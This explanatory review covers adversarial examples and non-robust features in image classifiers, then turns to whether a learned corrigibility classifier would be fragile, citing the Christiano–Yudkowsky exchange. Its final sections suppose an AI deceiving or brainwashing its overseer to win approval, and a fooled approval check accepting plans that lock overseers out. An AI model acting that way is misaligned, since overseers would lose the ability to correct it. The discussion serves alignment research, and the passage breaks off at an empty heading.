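The fixed-target networks are the most informative because they have learned to give visible shapes the wrong labels. If the rebuilt pictures contained only the shapes, these networks should score below chance. On CIFAR-10 they scored slightly above chance, at 14.3% here and between 11.1% and 13.2% with robust classifiers of other strengths. So copying the robust classifier's patterns into a new picture seems to have copied some of the faint patterns too.

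The evidence is suggestive but not very strong. The margin on CIFAR-10 is small. On ImageNet-9 it is larger, but if more than half of those pictures are dogs, as in Restricted ImageNet, 11% is not the right baseline. Robust classifiers also still use some fragile patterns, which may have survived the rebuilding for that reason alone. The experiment can only show that Type B features exist, and networks may well learn Type C features too.

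Springer and colleagues also tested how widely networks share features. An ordinary ResNet-50 correctly classified 58.3% of CIFAR-10 pictures rebuilt from the features of another ordinary network, but 79.9% of those rebuilt from the features of a slightly robust one. They attribute this to a visible pattern having many small parts, any of which can identify it. One network may rely on the whiskers and another on the fur, while both respond to the whole cat. This would explain why networks share some non-robust features but not all.

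### Patterns that depend on the training method

If non-robust features were part of what cats look like, they should be useful to networks trained by different methods. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* tests this with four methods. One is supervised learning, the usual training on labelled pictures. The other three use unlabelled pictures. *Contrastive learning* trains a network to match altered copies of the same picture, *masked image modelling* trains it to fill in missing patches, and *diffusion* trains it to remove noise. After each kind of training, a linear classifier learns from labelled examples to predict the category from the network's internal outputs.

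The study used supervised networks to build two training sets from CIFAR-10, one meant to contain only robust features and the other only non-robust features. It scored four training methods on each set by dividing a method's accuracy after training on that set by its accuracy after training on ordinary pictures. The lowest score was 0.791 for robust features and 0.307 for non-robust ones, and guessing would score a little over 0.1. The paper therefore describes non-robust features as shortcuts that work for one training method and are not truly useful.

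Part of the gap comes from the design of the test, though. Each picture in the non-robust set looks like a photograph of something unrelated to its label, with a faint added pattern that matches the label. Training without labels doesn't favor preserving the faint pattern over the visible photograph, so the linear classifier has little of the pattern to use. In the robust set, the visible content matches the label.

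An appendix reports a test that mostly avoids this problem by adding the non-robust features of a contrastive network to random noise, so there is no visible photograph to learn from instead. Contrastive learning on these images reached 60.0% accuracy on ordinary test pictures. Supervised learning reached only 18.7%, although it had the labels, while masked image modelling reached 10.1% and diffusion 13.7%. Features that one training method depends on can therefore be nearly useless to another.

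The study also tested attacks on a CIFAR-10 classifier that got 78.5% of pictures right. An attack on the contrastive training objective reduced accuracy only to 70.3%, while an attack on classification reduced it to 0.8%. However, a simplified version of the contrastive attack reduced accuracy to 33.2%, so the separation between the two objectives is not complete.

These results narrow the claim of Ilyas and colleagues but don't refute it, because networks trained on non-robust features recognise ordinary photographs. For the same reason, the study goes too far when it compares the features to *backdoors*, meaningless marks that an attacker adds to training pictures so that a network associates them with a class.

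The results undermine the idea that the data alone determine which fragile patterns a network uses. The training method appears to matter more than the network's design, because adversarial examples transfer poorly between training methods but transferred well between three designs of supervised network.

The same study also weakens a related result from Ilyas and colleagues, who reported that ordinary training on a set containing only robust features produces a partly robust network. Under AutoAttack, a combination of attacks that is harder to withstand than PGD, such a network classified only 18.9% of CIFAR-10 pictures correctly at the L2 limit of 0.5. A network trained by contrastive learning on a similar set classified 0.2% correctly at an L∞ limit of 4/255. Either the procedure for making these sets leaves many fragile patterns in the pictures, or networks become fragile during training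 even without them.

### How a network stores its features

One account of what happens inside the network is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions. Stevinson and colleagues point out that a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet computes scores for 1,000 categories from 512 numbers. Each category has its own direction in the space of those numbers, but at most 512 directions can all be at right angles to each other, so some of the 1,000 must overlap.

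Suppose that feature i has strength a_i and a direction v_i of length 1. When the network reads off feature j, it gets

$$a_j+\sum_{i\neq j}a_i\,(v_j\cdot v_i)$$

The sum, called *interference* from the other features, stays small on ordinary photographs because only a few features are active at a time. If feature j overlaps by 0.05 with each of 400 others, and ten of those are active with a strength of 1, they change its reading by at most 0.5, and usually less because their effects partly cancel. But an attacker who can shift every feature by 0.05, in whichever direction does the most harm, changes the reading by 0.05 + 400 × 0.05 × 0.05, or 1.05. Without the overlaps, the same attack would change it by only 0.05.

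*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) reports that small artificial networks become more vulnerable as they store more features per dimension, but it leaves open how far this explains adversarial examples in practice. Gorton and Lewis looked for signs of this mechanism in a ResNet-18 using *sparse autoencoders*, separate networks that break down a network's internal outputs into many features, only a few of which are active at once. At the last stage of the ResNet-18, an ordinary photograph activated 126 features on average, and one altered with PGD activated 351. An attack that works through many small overlaps between features would have this effect, but an unusual picture might activate extra features for other reasons.

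Gorton and Lewis had also found that adversarial training reduces superposition, but they could explain why only informally. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, from August 2026, proposes that adversarially trained networks stop representing non-robust features and so have fewer features to store. It tests this with small networks that compress 100 numbers into 20 and then reconstruct them. Thirty of the numbers stand for robust features and can be as large as 6, while the other 70 stand for non-robust features and never exceed 0.2. Most of the numbers are zero in any one example, and the study tested four levels of this sparsity. At every level, the adversarially trained network dropped exactly the 70 non-robust features. The ordinarily trained network kept all 100 features at the two sparsest levels, so it had room for them.

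The result is so clean partly because the attack is large. The settings imply that its length is about 1 or more, at least roughly five times the largest value a faint number can take, so it can easily overwhelm any of them. The experiment shows that adversarial training discards faint features, but because the networks had no categories to predict, it does not show that those features were useful in the sense of Ilyas and colleagues.

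The superposition account mostly adds to the data-based one. The data determine which patterns predict the category, and superposition describes how a network stores those patterns and how an attacker can exploit the storage. Gorton and Lewis use superposition to explain the relabelling experiments. They argue that a new network can learn from a perturbation because the perturbation contains overlapping combinations of features that really are useful. Stevinson and colleagues also present their account as an addition to the others.

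The two accounts disagree about whether a pattern that is fragile in one network must be fragile in every network. According to Ilyas and colleagues, any classifier that relies on patterns a small change can reverse will be vulnerable. Stevinson and colleagues hold that the same feature could be robust in a network that stores it at right angles to the directions that matter for the decision, and fragile in one where it overlaps with them. If they are right, a network with enough room for all its features could keep using them and still be robust.

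Their own experiments can't settle this. They found no adversarial examples in artificial networks with as many dimensions as classes, but the data for those networks contained no faint predictive patterns. Any change that altered a network's output also changed the true class.

### Non-robust features in medical images

*Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* found that networks that learned only from non-robust features did well above chance on all five medical image collections, which cover several kinds of imaging. To estimate how much these features contribute, the study also trained networks adversarially, so that they relied mainly on robust features, and compared them with ordinary networks on the original test images and on versions with noise, blur, altered contrast or compression.

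| | Ordinary network | Adversarially trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Tissue slides | 88.55% | 76.08% |
| Tissue slides, corrupted | 24.89% | 45.78% |
| Retinal scans | 82.90% | 72.60% |
| Retinal scans, corrupted | 27.72% | 60.90% |

Across the five collections, adversarial training lowered accuracy on clean pictures by 2 to 12 percentage points. It raised accuracy on corrupted pictures in every collection except the chest X-rays. The networks trained only on non-robust features did much worse on corrupted pictures, where most were barely better than guessing.

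So these patterns can predict a diagnosis on new pictures of the same sort, but a change in picture quality can destroy them even without an attacker. A hospital with a different scanner might have the same problem, although the study tested only artificial corruptions. It also used small, 32-by-32-pixel pictures and a single network design. Adversarial training changes more than a network's use of non-robust features, so these features may not account for the whole difference.

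### Misleading patterns without an attacker

A pattern that usually predicts the right category will sometimes point to the wrong one. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Jammers*, looked for cases where this misleads ordinary networks on unaltered photographs. They ran an ordinary ResNet-50 and an adversarially trained one on 50,000 ImageNet photographs:

| | Robust network right | Robust network wrong |
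|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network right | 33,071 (66.1%) | 5,002 (10.0%) |
| Ordinary network wrong | 2,140 (4.3%) | 9,787 (19.6%) |

They call the 2,140 photographs that only the robust network got right *jammed*. With other networks, including some of very different design, the share of jammed photographs ranged from 3.1% to 5.3%. Their explanation is that the fine detail in a jammed photograph points to a wrong category and overrides the visible content, which the robust network follows.

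Several of their tests support a role for fine detail. When they removed it with a low-pass filter, the ordinary network got up to 31.8% of the jammed photographs right. On the photographs that only the ordinary network had got right, the same kind of filter reduced its accuracy from 100% to as little as 23.7%.

They also transplanted the fine detail of jammed photographs onto photographs that both networks had classified correctly. If the detail were misleading on its own, the ordinary network should have given the altered photograph the same wrong category as the jammed one. It did so in only 0.17% of cases. The detail seems to mislead the network only in combination with the shapes it came with, which fits the view of Springer and colleagues that fragile patterns are often parts of visible ones.

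Which photographs are jammed depends heavily on the network. When two networks had different designs, typically less than 15% of the photographs jammed for either were jammed for both. Even for a single pair of networks, after 2% was trimmed from the edges of the photographs, 738 of the 2,140 jammed photographs were no longer jammed and 873 others became jammed. Zhang and colleagues conclude that small changes to photographs change which ones produce errors without making errors rarer.

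This turnover also makes the filtering result less impressive. The ordinary network got every jammed photograph wrong by definition, so any change to these photographs could only raise its score on them. A barely noticeable crop moved about a third of them out of the group, about the same share as the filter corrected, though some may have left because the robust network now got them wrong. Two ordinary networks trained from different starting weights would also classify some photographs differently. Many of the jammed photographs are therefore probably borderline cases, where almost any disturbance can change the network's answer. The ordinary network was still more accurate overall, and the photographs only it got right outnumbered those only the robust network got right by more than two to one.

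### Artefact or knowledge

Even a pattern that reliably predicts the category might not be a property of the thing in the picture. Buckner (2020), in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, argues that some patterns are *artefacts*, which carry information but are partly produced by the instrument, and that the debate had wrongly assumed every pattern is either signal or noise. A lens flare in a photograph helps locate the sun, but its shape and colour depend as much on the lens as on the light. People who know how lenses work can use the flare as evidence without mistaking it for an object in the sky.

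However, a pattern that people cannot see is not necessarily an artefact. Some birds have an additional type of colour receptor and see contrasts in plumage that looks uniformly dull to people. Those contrasts are real, and a scientist who ignored them might not understand why a mating display works.

Buckner connects the problem to a riddle by the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Something is *grue* if it is green before a certain future date or blue after it. Every emerald examined so far fits both "emeralds are green" and "emeralds are grue", yet people expect only the first to hold in future. The philosopher W. V. Quine replied that evolution has shaped people to notice properties that are useful for prediction, such as green. This gives people some reason to trust the properties they notice, but it doesn't show that other properties are unreliable. Evolution did not prepare anyone to predict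 how proteins fold, for instance. The deep learning system AlphaFold did better on 40 of 43 test proteins than the best models built on principles that people understand, and Buckner speculates that it may have done so by using patterns similar to non-robust features.

Whether a pattern counts as an artefact also depends on what people want to use it for. A pattern left by the camera is as good as any other for sorting more photographs from the same collection, but it is an artefact if the aim is to learn about cats.

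Buckner suggests finding out where each kind of feature comes from. Some image-generating networks used to leave checkerboard patterns in their output. Researchers traced these patterns to the step size of one operation and found ways to reduce them. If changing a similar setting made a non-robust feature appear or disappear, that would be good evidence that the feature is an artefact.

He also recommends *triangulation*, which means asking the same question with very different methods. Supervised networks of different designs share many non-robust features, which suggests that the features are real, but networks that learn without labels mostly don't share them, which suggests that they are by-products of supervised training. Triangulation is hard to do well because researchers can't know which methods are different enough to count as independent until they know which training choices produce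 a feature.

A third kind of evidence would come from causal interventions. If changing a pattern in a protein changed how the protein folds, the pattern could hardly be an artefact. The test is harder to apply to photographs, because editing a picture of a cat doesn't change the cat, whether the edit alters fine detail or erases the ears. Researchers would have to intervene before the picture is taken, by photographing different cats with the same camera and the same cat with different cameras. A pattern would carry information about cats if it changed with the cat, and would be an artefact if it changed only with the camera.

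## Training classifiers not to use non-robust features

Ordinary training teaches a classifier to use any pattern that predicts the label, including fragile ones. Researchers can remove the fragile patterns from the training pictures, or change the loss so that relying on them no longer helps. Removing them has so far protected classifiers only against quite small changes to a picture. Changing the loss works considerably better, but the resulting classifiers are less accurate on ordinary photographs, take far more computation to train, and still classify many unusual pictures differently from how people do.

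### Building a robust training set

To build a training set without the fragile patterns, Ilyas and colleagues tried to copy into new pictures only what a robust classifier responds to. For CIFAR-10 they did the following:

1. Train a classifier adversarially, and treat the outputs of its second-to-last layer, written g(x), as its features.
2. Pair each training picture x with another training picture, chosen at random whatever its class.
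3. Adjust the random picture by gradient descent, in 1,000 steps, until its features are as close as possible to those of x. In symbols, find the picture x_r that minimises ‖g(x_r) − g(x)‖₂.
4. Give x_r the label of x.
5. Train a new network on these pictures in the ordinary way.

A new picture labelled "cat" may have started out as a truck or a frog, so whatever remains of the starting picture doesn't help predict "cat". Only the features that the robust classifier uses should predict the label. This assumes that copying those features doesn't change any other patterns in the picture, which nobody can guarantee.

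As a control, Ilyas and colleagues built a second set with an ordinary classifier in place of the robust one. To people, the control pictures mostly still look like the random pictures they started from. The table gives the accuracy of the resulting networks on the CIFAR-10 test pictures, with and without an attack:

| Training | No attack | L2 limit 0.25 | L2 limit 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, on photographs | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
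| Ordinary, on the control set | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary, on the robust set | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Adversarial, on photographs | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |

The network in the third row was trained without attacks, yet it classified almost half of the pictures correctly under the weaker attack. The control shows that this robustness doesn't come from the rebuilding procedure itself. Ilyas and colleagues also tried attacks with up to 2,500 steps and with a different loss, which lowered the accuracy by at most two more points. Networks of other designs gave the same results, so the pictures don't simply encode the robust classifier's weights.

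The same training method can therefore produce a more or less fragile network depending on the training pictures. But the network trained on the robust set is still much less robust than the adversarially trained one. Against attacks within the 0.25 limit, it correctly classified 77.33% of its own training pictures, 62.49% of test pictures rebuilt in the same way, and 48.27% of ordinary test pictures. It is less robust on new pictures than on its training pictures, and even less robust on ordinary photographs because they differ from the rebuilt pictures it learned from.

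### Why the robust set is not robust enough

Crawford and colleagues repeated the experiment with L∞ limits:

| Training | No attack | 3/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, on photographs | 94.1% | 3.7% | 0.7% |
| Ordinary, on the control set | 81.5% | 3.4% | 2.0% |
| Ordinary, on the robust set | 84.5% | 42.2% | 2.0% |
| Adversarial, on photographs | 87.8% | 83.2% | 61.6% |

The robust set helps a great deal at a perturbation limit of 3/255 but is no better than the control at 8/255. This is compatible with the original result, because a limit of 3/255 allows an L2 distance of up to 0.65, close to what Ilyas and colleagues tested, while 8/255 allows up to 1.74.

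Crawford and colleagues tested whether the network had learned robust features but still failed because it had many adversarial bugs. They used their score for how far an attack carries over to other networks. At 8/255, only 9.6% of the successful attacks scored below 0.10, so bugs can't account for most of the failures.

They then repeated the rebuilding procedure with the new network as the source of features. If it had learned robust features, people should have been able to recognise the copied animals and vehicles in the results, but the pictures looked mostly like their random starting points, as in the control set. The network had apparently learned fragile patterns again, although its training pictures were supposed to be free of them.

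Crawford and colleagues think this happens because robust features are partly made up of non-robust ones, as Springer and colleagues had argued, so an ordinary network can learn the small parts instead of the whole. The evidence is limited because the rebuilt pictures are compared by eye and the score can count a shared fault as a feature. However, the low scores under AutoAttack in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* are consistent with this explanation. Cleaning the data makes a classifier less fragile, but as long as training rewards only accuracy, the classifier can still learn other fragile patterns.

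### Putting the attacker into the loss

Adversarial training minimises the loss on the worst allowed version of each picture:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[\max_{\delta\in\Delta(x)} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\right]$$

The inner maximum is the highest loss an attacker can cause with a change δ from the allowed set Δ(x), and PGD finds it approximately. The outer minimum is over the weights θ, which training chooses to keep this worst-case loss low on average.

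Adversarial training changes what a classifier learns from the artificial data of Tsipras and colleagues. With the simple linear loss, each unit of weight on the average of the weak coordinates lowers the ordinary loss by 0.95. Under attack, the average's correlation with the label becomes −0.95, so the same unit of weight raises the adversarial loss by 0.95. A negative weight would raise the loss even more, because the attacker would then push the other way, so the best weight is zero. The robust first coordinate keeps its weight because its correlation is still 0.84 under attack.

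### Mixing two measures of distance

Ilyas and colleagues also worked out what adversarial training learns in their problem with two bell-shaped clouds of points. Ordinary training finds the true centre μ\* and covariance Σ\*. Their Theorem 2 concerns training against an attacker who can move each point by a small distance ε. The classifier still learns the true centre, but its covariance becomes

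$$\Sigma_r=\tfrac12\Sigma_*+\tfrac1\lambda I+\sqrt{\tfrac1\lambda\Sigma_*+\tfrac14\Sigma_*^2}$$

Here I is the identity matrix, which describes a perfectly round cloud, and λ is a number that falls as ε rises. If ε is almost zero, λ is huge, the terms with 1/λ vanish, and the formula gives back Σ\*. With a stronger attacker, the round part counts for more. (The proof uses a slightly simplified attacker, but the difference disappears as the number of dimensions grows.)

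The flattened cloud from before has variances of 1.8 and 0.2. The classifier divides by the variances, so if the centres are equally far apart on both axes, a step along the narrow axis counts nine times as much as an equal step along the wide one. With λ = 10, the learned variances are about 2.00 and 0.37, so the ratio drops from 9 to 5.3 and the classifier relies less on the narrow axis, even though that axis is as informative as before.

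Ilyas and colleagues describe this blending of the data's own distance with the L2 distance as imposing a *prior*, an assumption that comes from the designers instead of the data. This prior assumes little, since the designers specify a norm and a limit but nothing about what cats look like.

Even so, adversarial training can make the classifier easier to understand. In the example, adversarial training with λ = 10 reduces the angle between the direction in which the score rises fastest and the line between the two centres from about 39 degrees to about 34. Ilyas and colleagues prove a result of this kind for the worst-placed centres, and suggest that it explains why the gradients of robust image classifiers look more meaningful to people.

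### A perfect boundary that ordinary training misses

In the two-cloud problem, making the classifier robust reduces its accuracy because the clouds overlap and the classifier stops using some useful evidence. But ordinary training can also miss a boundary that is both perfectly accurate and perfectly robust, as in the other example from Ilyas and colleagues.

Suppose, for example, that every dog has the coordinates (1, 0.1) and every cat (−1, −0.1). Either coordinate alone identifies the animal without error. After the scaling that the definitions require, both have a correlation of 1 with the label, so a training method that uses only correlation gives them equal weight. In the original units, the classifier computes x₁ + 10x₂, which is 2 for a dog. An attacker who can lower each coordinate by 0.2 lowers this sum by 2.2, to −0.2, and the classifier labels the dog a cat. A classifier that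 used only the first coordinate would compute 0.8 and still label the dog correctly.

Adversarial training produces that second classifier, because an attack can reverse x₂ but not x₁. In the example of Ilyas and colleagues, too, robust training works by making the classifier ignore a coordinate that predicts the label. On data like these, a classifier loses no accuracy when it becomes robust. If images of cats and dogs are like these data, as human performance suggests, at least part of the accuracy that robust image classifiers lose today is due to training methods and limited data.

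### The cost in accuracy

For now the loss is substantial. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 robust networks with ordinary ones. The robust networks come from RobustBench, a public leaderboard that ranks networks by accuracy under AutoAttack. The table shows the leaderboard's top entries as of July 2026, the newest from 2024. CIFAR-100 is a version of CIFAR-10 with a hundred classes.

| Test | Best ordinary network, no attack | Most robust network, no attack | Most robust network, attacked | Average cost for the same or a similar design |
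|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | 99.50% | 95.51% | 87.28% | 3.5 points |
| CIFAR-10, L∞ 8/255 | 99.50% | 93.6% | 75.28% | 7.6 points |
| ImageNet, L∞ 4/255 | 91.00% | 78.80% | 62.12% | 8.5 points |
| CIFAR-100, L∞ 8/255 | 96.08% | 75.13% | 44.78% | 17.5 points |

The last column is the fairest measure of how much robust training reduces accuracy, since the best ordinary networks often have better designs. About half of these comparisons use a related design because nobody had published a figure for the exact one. With exact matches only, the average reduction ranges from 4.0 to 14.0 points. Only two robust networks beat their ordinary counterparts, both by about 0.4 points.

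Training classifiers not to use non-robust features reduces accuracy most where the categories are hardest to tell apart. We would expect this if ordinary networks get some of their accuracy from non-robust features, although harder tasks also leave more room for any method to do worse.

### More data and larger networks

Robust training also needs more data. Ilyas and colleagues discuss a theoretical model in which a single example is enough to learn an accurate but fragile classifier, while a robust one takes on the order of √d examples, where d is the number of values in each example. For a CIFAR-10 picture, √d is about 55. Under their framework, the reason may be that a classifier that can't use non-robust features gets less information from each picture. A robust classifier also has to be larger, because its decision boundary is more complicated.

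Bartoldson and colleagues measured how far scale can go on CIFAR-10. They trained networks with 6 to 316 million adjustable weights on 5 to 100 million artificial pictures from image generators, and fitted a formula to the resulting losses:

$$L=\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}+E$$

N is the number of weights, and D is the number of training pictures. The other letters are constants, of which B and E depend on the quality of the pictures. The first two terms shrink as N and D grow, and E is the loss that remains however large N and D become. With good pictures, the most efficient way to reduce the loss is to increase N and D at about the same rate.

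A network sized using the formula reached 71.59% accuracy under AutoAttack, about one percentage point above the previous record for the same training method, with less than a third as many weights. A larger network reached 73.71%. The top leaderboard score has since risen by less than two points.

Bartoldson and colleagues predict that accuracy under attack will level off near 90%, even with unlimited data of perfect quality. They estimate that reaching the human level would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest chips of 2024. Their best network took a little over 10²¹ operations. An extrapolation over nine powers of ten is very uncertain, and it assumes that nobody finds a better method, but it suggests that enlarging today's networks is unlikely to solve the problem.

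Part of the shortfall comes from attacked pictures that no longer fit their label. Three members of the team looked at the 2,629 test pictures on which attacks had fooled their best network. They classed 727 as invalid, based on their own answers and GPT-4's. In 39% of the invalid pictures, most of the three people gave the same wrong answer as the network. Leaving out the invalid pictures raises the network's score from 73.71% to 79.49%. On the same pictures, people would score an estimated 96.46%, about 17 points higher, assuming they got right every picture that the network did.

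### Scale without adversarial training

Today's large vision models learn from far more pictures than CIFAR-10 classifiers do, usually without adversarial training. The extra data seems to make them only a little more robust. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) tested 36 vision models, including CLIP, SigLIP 2 and PaliGemma, which learned from pictures together with text. Ten times as much training data reduced the success rate of attacks by about 3.2% on average, and a model ten times as large reduced it by about 13.4%. The tests included ordinary corruptions such as those in ImageNet-C, a standard set of degraded photographs, so the figures don't measure robustness to PGD-style attacks alone.

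Making a model larger may not, by itself, protect it from deliberate attack. *Dithering Defense* (2026) attacked three sizes of DINOv2, a widely used model trained on pictures without labels or text, on the task of finding photographs that match a query. The score, from 0 to 100%, measures how near the top of the list the right photographs appear. Every attack pushed it below 1.6% for all three models, though the largest has about 14 times as many weights as the smallest.

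GPT-4 correctly classified 44% of the 2,629 pictures from the CIFAR-10 study, compared with about 64% for the average person. This comparison is now mostly of historical interest. It is little evidence of how easily an attacker could fool GPT-4 itself, because the attacks targeted a different network.

### Protection against other kinds of change

Adversarial training protects a classifier against the kinds of changes it was trained on, but much less against others. Even a larger change of the same kind can fool it. Crawford and colleagues' adversarially trained network was 61.6% accurate against perturbations of size 8/255, but only 14.2% accurate at 16/255.

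Adversarial training can make a network less accurate on other kinds of changes, including ones that involve no attacker, because it shifts the network's sensitivity as well as reducing it. The network becomes less sensitive to fine and medium ripples in a picture, but more sensitive to the broadest ones. Fog consists mainly of broad ripples. On pictures with artificial fog, which most people would find easy to classify, adversarial training lowered accuracy from 85.7% to 55.3%. It did similar harm when the contrast changed.

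A classifier that is "robust" in the technical sense can be more fragile than an ordinary one in everyday conditions. The effect depends on the images and the type of corruption. In the medical collections, adversarial training mostly improved accuracy on degraded images. Designers could add fog to the set of allowed changes, but only if they anticipated it.

### Comparing robust classifiers with people

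If adversarial training moves a classifier towards the human category, people should often notice the changes that fool a robust classifier. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, tested this with the nine classes of Restricted ImageNet. They altered photographs to fool either an ordinary ResNet-50 or a robust one, showed each result to people for a fifth of a second, and asked which of the nine classes it belonged to. They limited each change to an L2 size of 30, or about 20 levels out of 255 if the change is spread evenly across the image. By comparison, two unrelated ImageNet photographs are typically about 130 apart, according to *Ironing Out the Squiggles*.

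The changes that fooled the ordinary network hardly affected people. Changes made with a robust network led people to stop choosing the original category about 90% of the time. When the change aimed at a particular class, people chose that class 60% of the time, compared with 11% expected from guessing. Blending in a real photograph of the target class, within the same limit, had no such effect. Longer viewing made little difference, so the short exposure doesn't explain the result.

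This is good evidence that robust networks respond to many of the patterns that people use. People typically needed a change about twice as large as a robust network did, so the match isn't exact. *Ironing Out the Squiggles* takes the experiment as a hopeful sign that better training can remove the irregularities in learned boundaries. That would fit Paul Christiano's conjecture that the main obstacle is a lack of capacity and data.

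A newer experiment by Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), reported in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, gives reason for caution. They compared four of the most robust ImageNet classifiers in pairs, searching an image generator's outputs for pictures that one classifier confidently called, say, a lion and the other a race car. Sixty people then chose between the two labels, with ten people judging each of the 1,008 pictures.

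Each classifier agreed with people on 48.6% to 51.3% of its pictures, which is no better than chance. The other participants' majority answer predicted a person's answer 85.0% to 86.8% of the time. The classifiers' figures sound worse than they are, because the design forces their average to be 50%. Whichever label a person picks, exactly one of the two classifiers agrees. None of the four classifiers had a boundary much closer to the human one than the others, a difference the experiment could have detected.

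Reznik and colleagues also gave the same pictures to 17 robust networks that hadn't been used to make them. These networks agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time on average, while people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. Robust classifiers disagree about these pictures, so agreement on normal photographs would be much higher. But the more robust of the 17 networks agreed with people no more often than the others did, which suggests that higher leaderboard scores alone won't close this gap.

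The two experiments are consistent if adversarial training corrects the boundary near photographs but leaves it largely unconstrained further away. Gaziv and colleagues made limited changes to photographs. Reznik and colleagues searched everything that an image generator could produce, including strange objects unlike anything in photographs. People still mostly agreed on what to call these objects.

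Raising the limit in training would not extend the correction very far. Adversarial training gives every picture within the limit the label of the original photograph. That label is already wrong for some CIFAR-10 pictures at 8/255, and it would often be wrong at the distances in Gaziv and colleagues' experiment. A classifier trained that way would learn to call a picture a dog when people see a cat. The alternative is to ask people to label the altered pictures. As one reader of *Ironing Out the Squiggles* pointed out, this is slow and expensive because a network needs so many examples, and the answers may not be reliable because adversarial examples can fool people too.

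## The argument that a learned corrigibility classifier would be fragile

Before acting on a plan, an AI system could check it by predicting whether its overseer would approve. If the predictions were accurate, the system would be corrigible, because overseers approve of being kept informed and in control. But the check would be a learned function, and some researchers expect it to be as fragile as an ordinary image classifier.

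The argument has five premises:

1. People can recognise corrigible behaviour, at least in clear cases.
2. Training contains no direct measure of corrigibility, only the overseer's approval.
3. Some properties of a plan predict approval but can easily change while the plan stays exactly as corrigible as before.
4. Training makes use of any property that predicts approval.
5. Something, such as the system's own search for effective plans, will produce plans in which those properties and corrigibility come apart.

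If all five are true, the check will accept some plans that any informed person would call clear violations. Much of the argument comes from a disagreement between Paul Christiano, who works on making AI systems do what people want, and Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

### An easy concept and a broad basin

In *Corrigibility* (2017), Christiano considered an *approval-directed* system, which chooses actions by predicting how happy the overseer would be with each one. Such a system turns off when the overseer presses the off button because the overseer prefers it to. Christiano argued that even a rough model of people is enough to predict that they want this and don't want to be lied to. He thought that judging whether a plan misleads somebody is much easier than inventing a plan that does.

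Christiano also argued that small mistakes would tend to correct themselves, which he called a broad basin of attraction. A system with only a rough model of the overseer's wishes would still predict that the overseer wants that model improved, so it would help people correct it. He compared this to walking along the bottom of a ravine, where a stray step leads back to the path, rather than along a balance beam.

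But he limited the claim about easy prediction mostly to situations like those in training, and set aside the question of how reliable the predictor would be. He named adversarial training as the most plausible remedy, and granted in a postscript that learned corrigibility cannot protect a system against failures of robustness. The basin gives little help with such failures, because the system and its overseer can correct a mistake only if it leaves them able to do so. If the check wrongly accepts a plan that locks the overseer out, there may be no later chance to correct the error.

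### The exchange of 2018

*Ironing Out the Squiggles* quotes Yudkowsky's reply, a 2018 comment on a summary of Christiano's research. He expected any function learned from human labels to contain the "weird squiggles" that adversarial examples expose in image networks. He didn't think any realistic amount of computing power would remove them, or that anyone would have a competitive training method free of them by the time people tried to build human-level AI. He thought a system's own planning would make the problem worse, because any plan that achieves a difficult goal is unusual compared with a random one.

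Christiano answered that a network probably needs to be larger and have more data to classify every slightly altered picture correctly than to classify most pictures correctly. He thought adversarial training would probably work with a large enough network and enough data. Later image experiments confirmed that robustness takes more capacity and data, but they did not show that a realistic amount is enough.

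Christiano also thought that Yudkowsky was asking the wrong question. Yudkowsky seemed to be asking how likely a system trained to be corrigible in one situation is to stay corrigible in a new one. Christiano wanted to know how much larger a model must be if it has to behave corrigibly on all inputs as well as do its job. He hoped it wouldn't have to be much larger, because it wouldn't need to copy human judgement exactly. It would only have to avoid irreversible disasters, and it could leave a very wide margin around them. Developers could correct lesser mistakes by adding the strange situations the system encountered to its training data and retraining it.

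A wide margin would help, but developers can't create one just by requiring a higher score from the corrigibility classifier. Attacks on ordinary image classifiers produce wrong answers with high confidence, so a corrigibility classifier that is fooled could give a dangerous plan a very high score.

Another participant objected that when an AI does something as large as preventing a nuclear war, avoiding catastrophe is part of every decision and cannot be treated as a separate, easier task. Having several copies of the system vote on each decision would only remove errors that the copies make independently. Separately trained image networks often misclassify the same adversarial example, and identical copies would share even more weaknesses.

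Neither Christiano nor Yudkowsky claimed to be certain. Christiano thought there was more than a one-in-three chance that alignment methods would scale easily. He compared such methods to a cryptography library, which takes work to write but then keeps messages secure as computers get faster. He thought Yudkowsky was more than 90% sure that alignment methods wouldn't scale this way.

They also disagreed about whether deference suits an intelligent mind. Yudkowsky compared a corrigible superintelligence to one that believes 51 is a prime number and keeps believing it however much it learns. This objection is about whether a system would stay corrigible as it became more intelligent. It is separate from the fragility argument, and even a perfectly robust classifier would not resolve it.

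### Two gaps

A learned check can go wrong in two ways. An overseer who is tired, misinformed or deceived may approve a plan that isn't corrigible, and the check then learns the mistake. The check may also rely on features that don't always match the overseer's approval, and so predict approval for a plan that the overseer would reject on sight.

Each gap needs its own remedy. Even if a perfect overseer labelled 50,000 plans, a classifier trained on them could still misjudge other plans, just as image classifiers trained on correct labels misclassify some images. And a classifier that perfectly predicted what a gullible overseer would approve would also approve every bad plan that fooled the overseer.

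*“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics* (2026) describes an approval-directed system, which consults the overseer's present judgement. (IDA is a training scheme of Christiano's that the post rejects.) A system that tries to maximise the approval it will receive later has a reason to deceive or brainwash the overseer, but the present overseer would object to a plan to brainwash them. However, a person considers several plans a second on an ordinary day, and an AI doing important work would probably need billions or trillions of evaluations. No human overseer can supply that many, so the system needs a learned substitute, and the post raises the question of what happens when the substitute and the real overseer disagree.

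The post suggests that human pride works in a similar way, though it doesn't claim to have a solution. For example, Alex admires Hugh, who values honesty. Alex won't trick Hugh into believing that Alex is honest, because the Hugh he imagines would be appalled by the plan. One reader replied that if the imagined approval drifts away from what is good, nothing corrects it.

### An invented example

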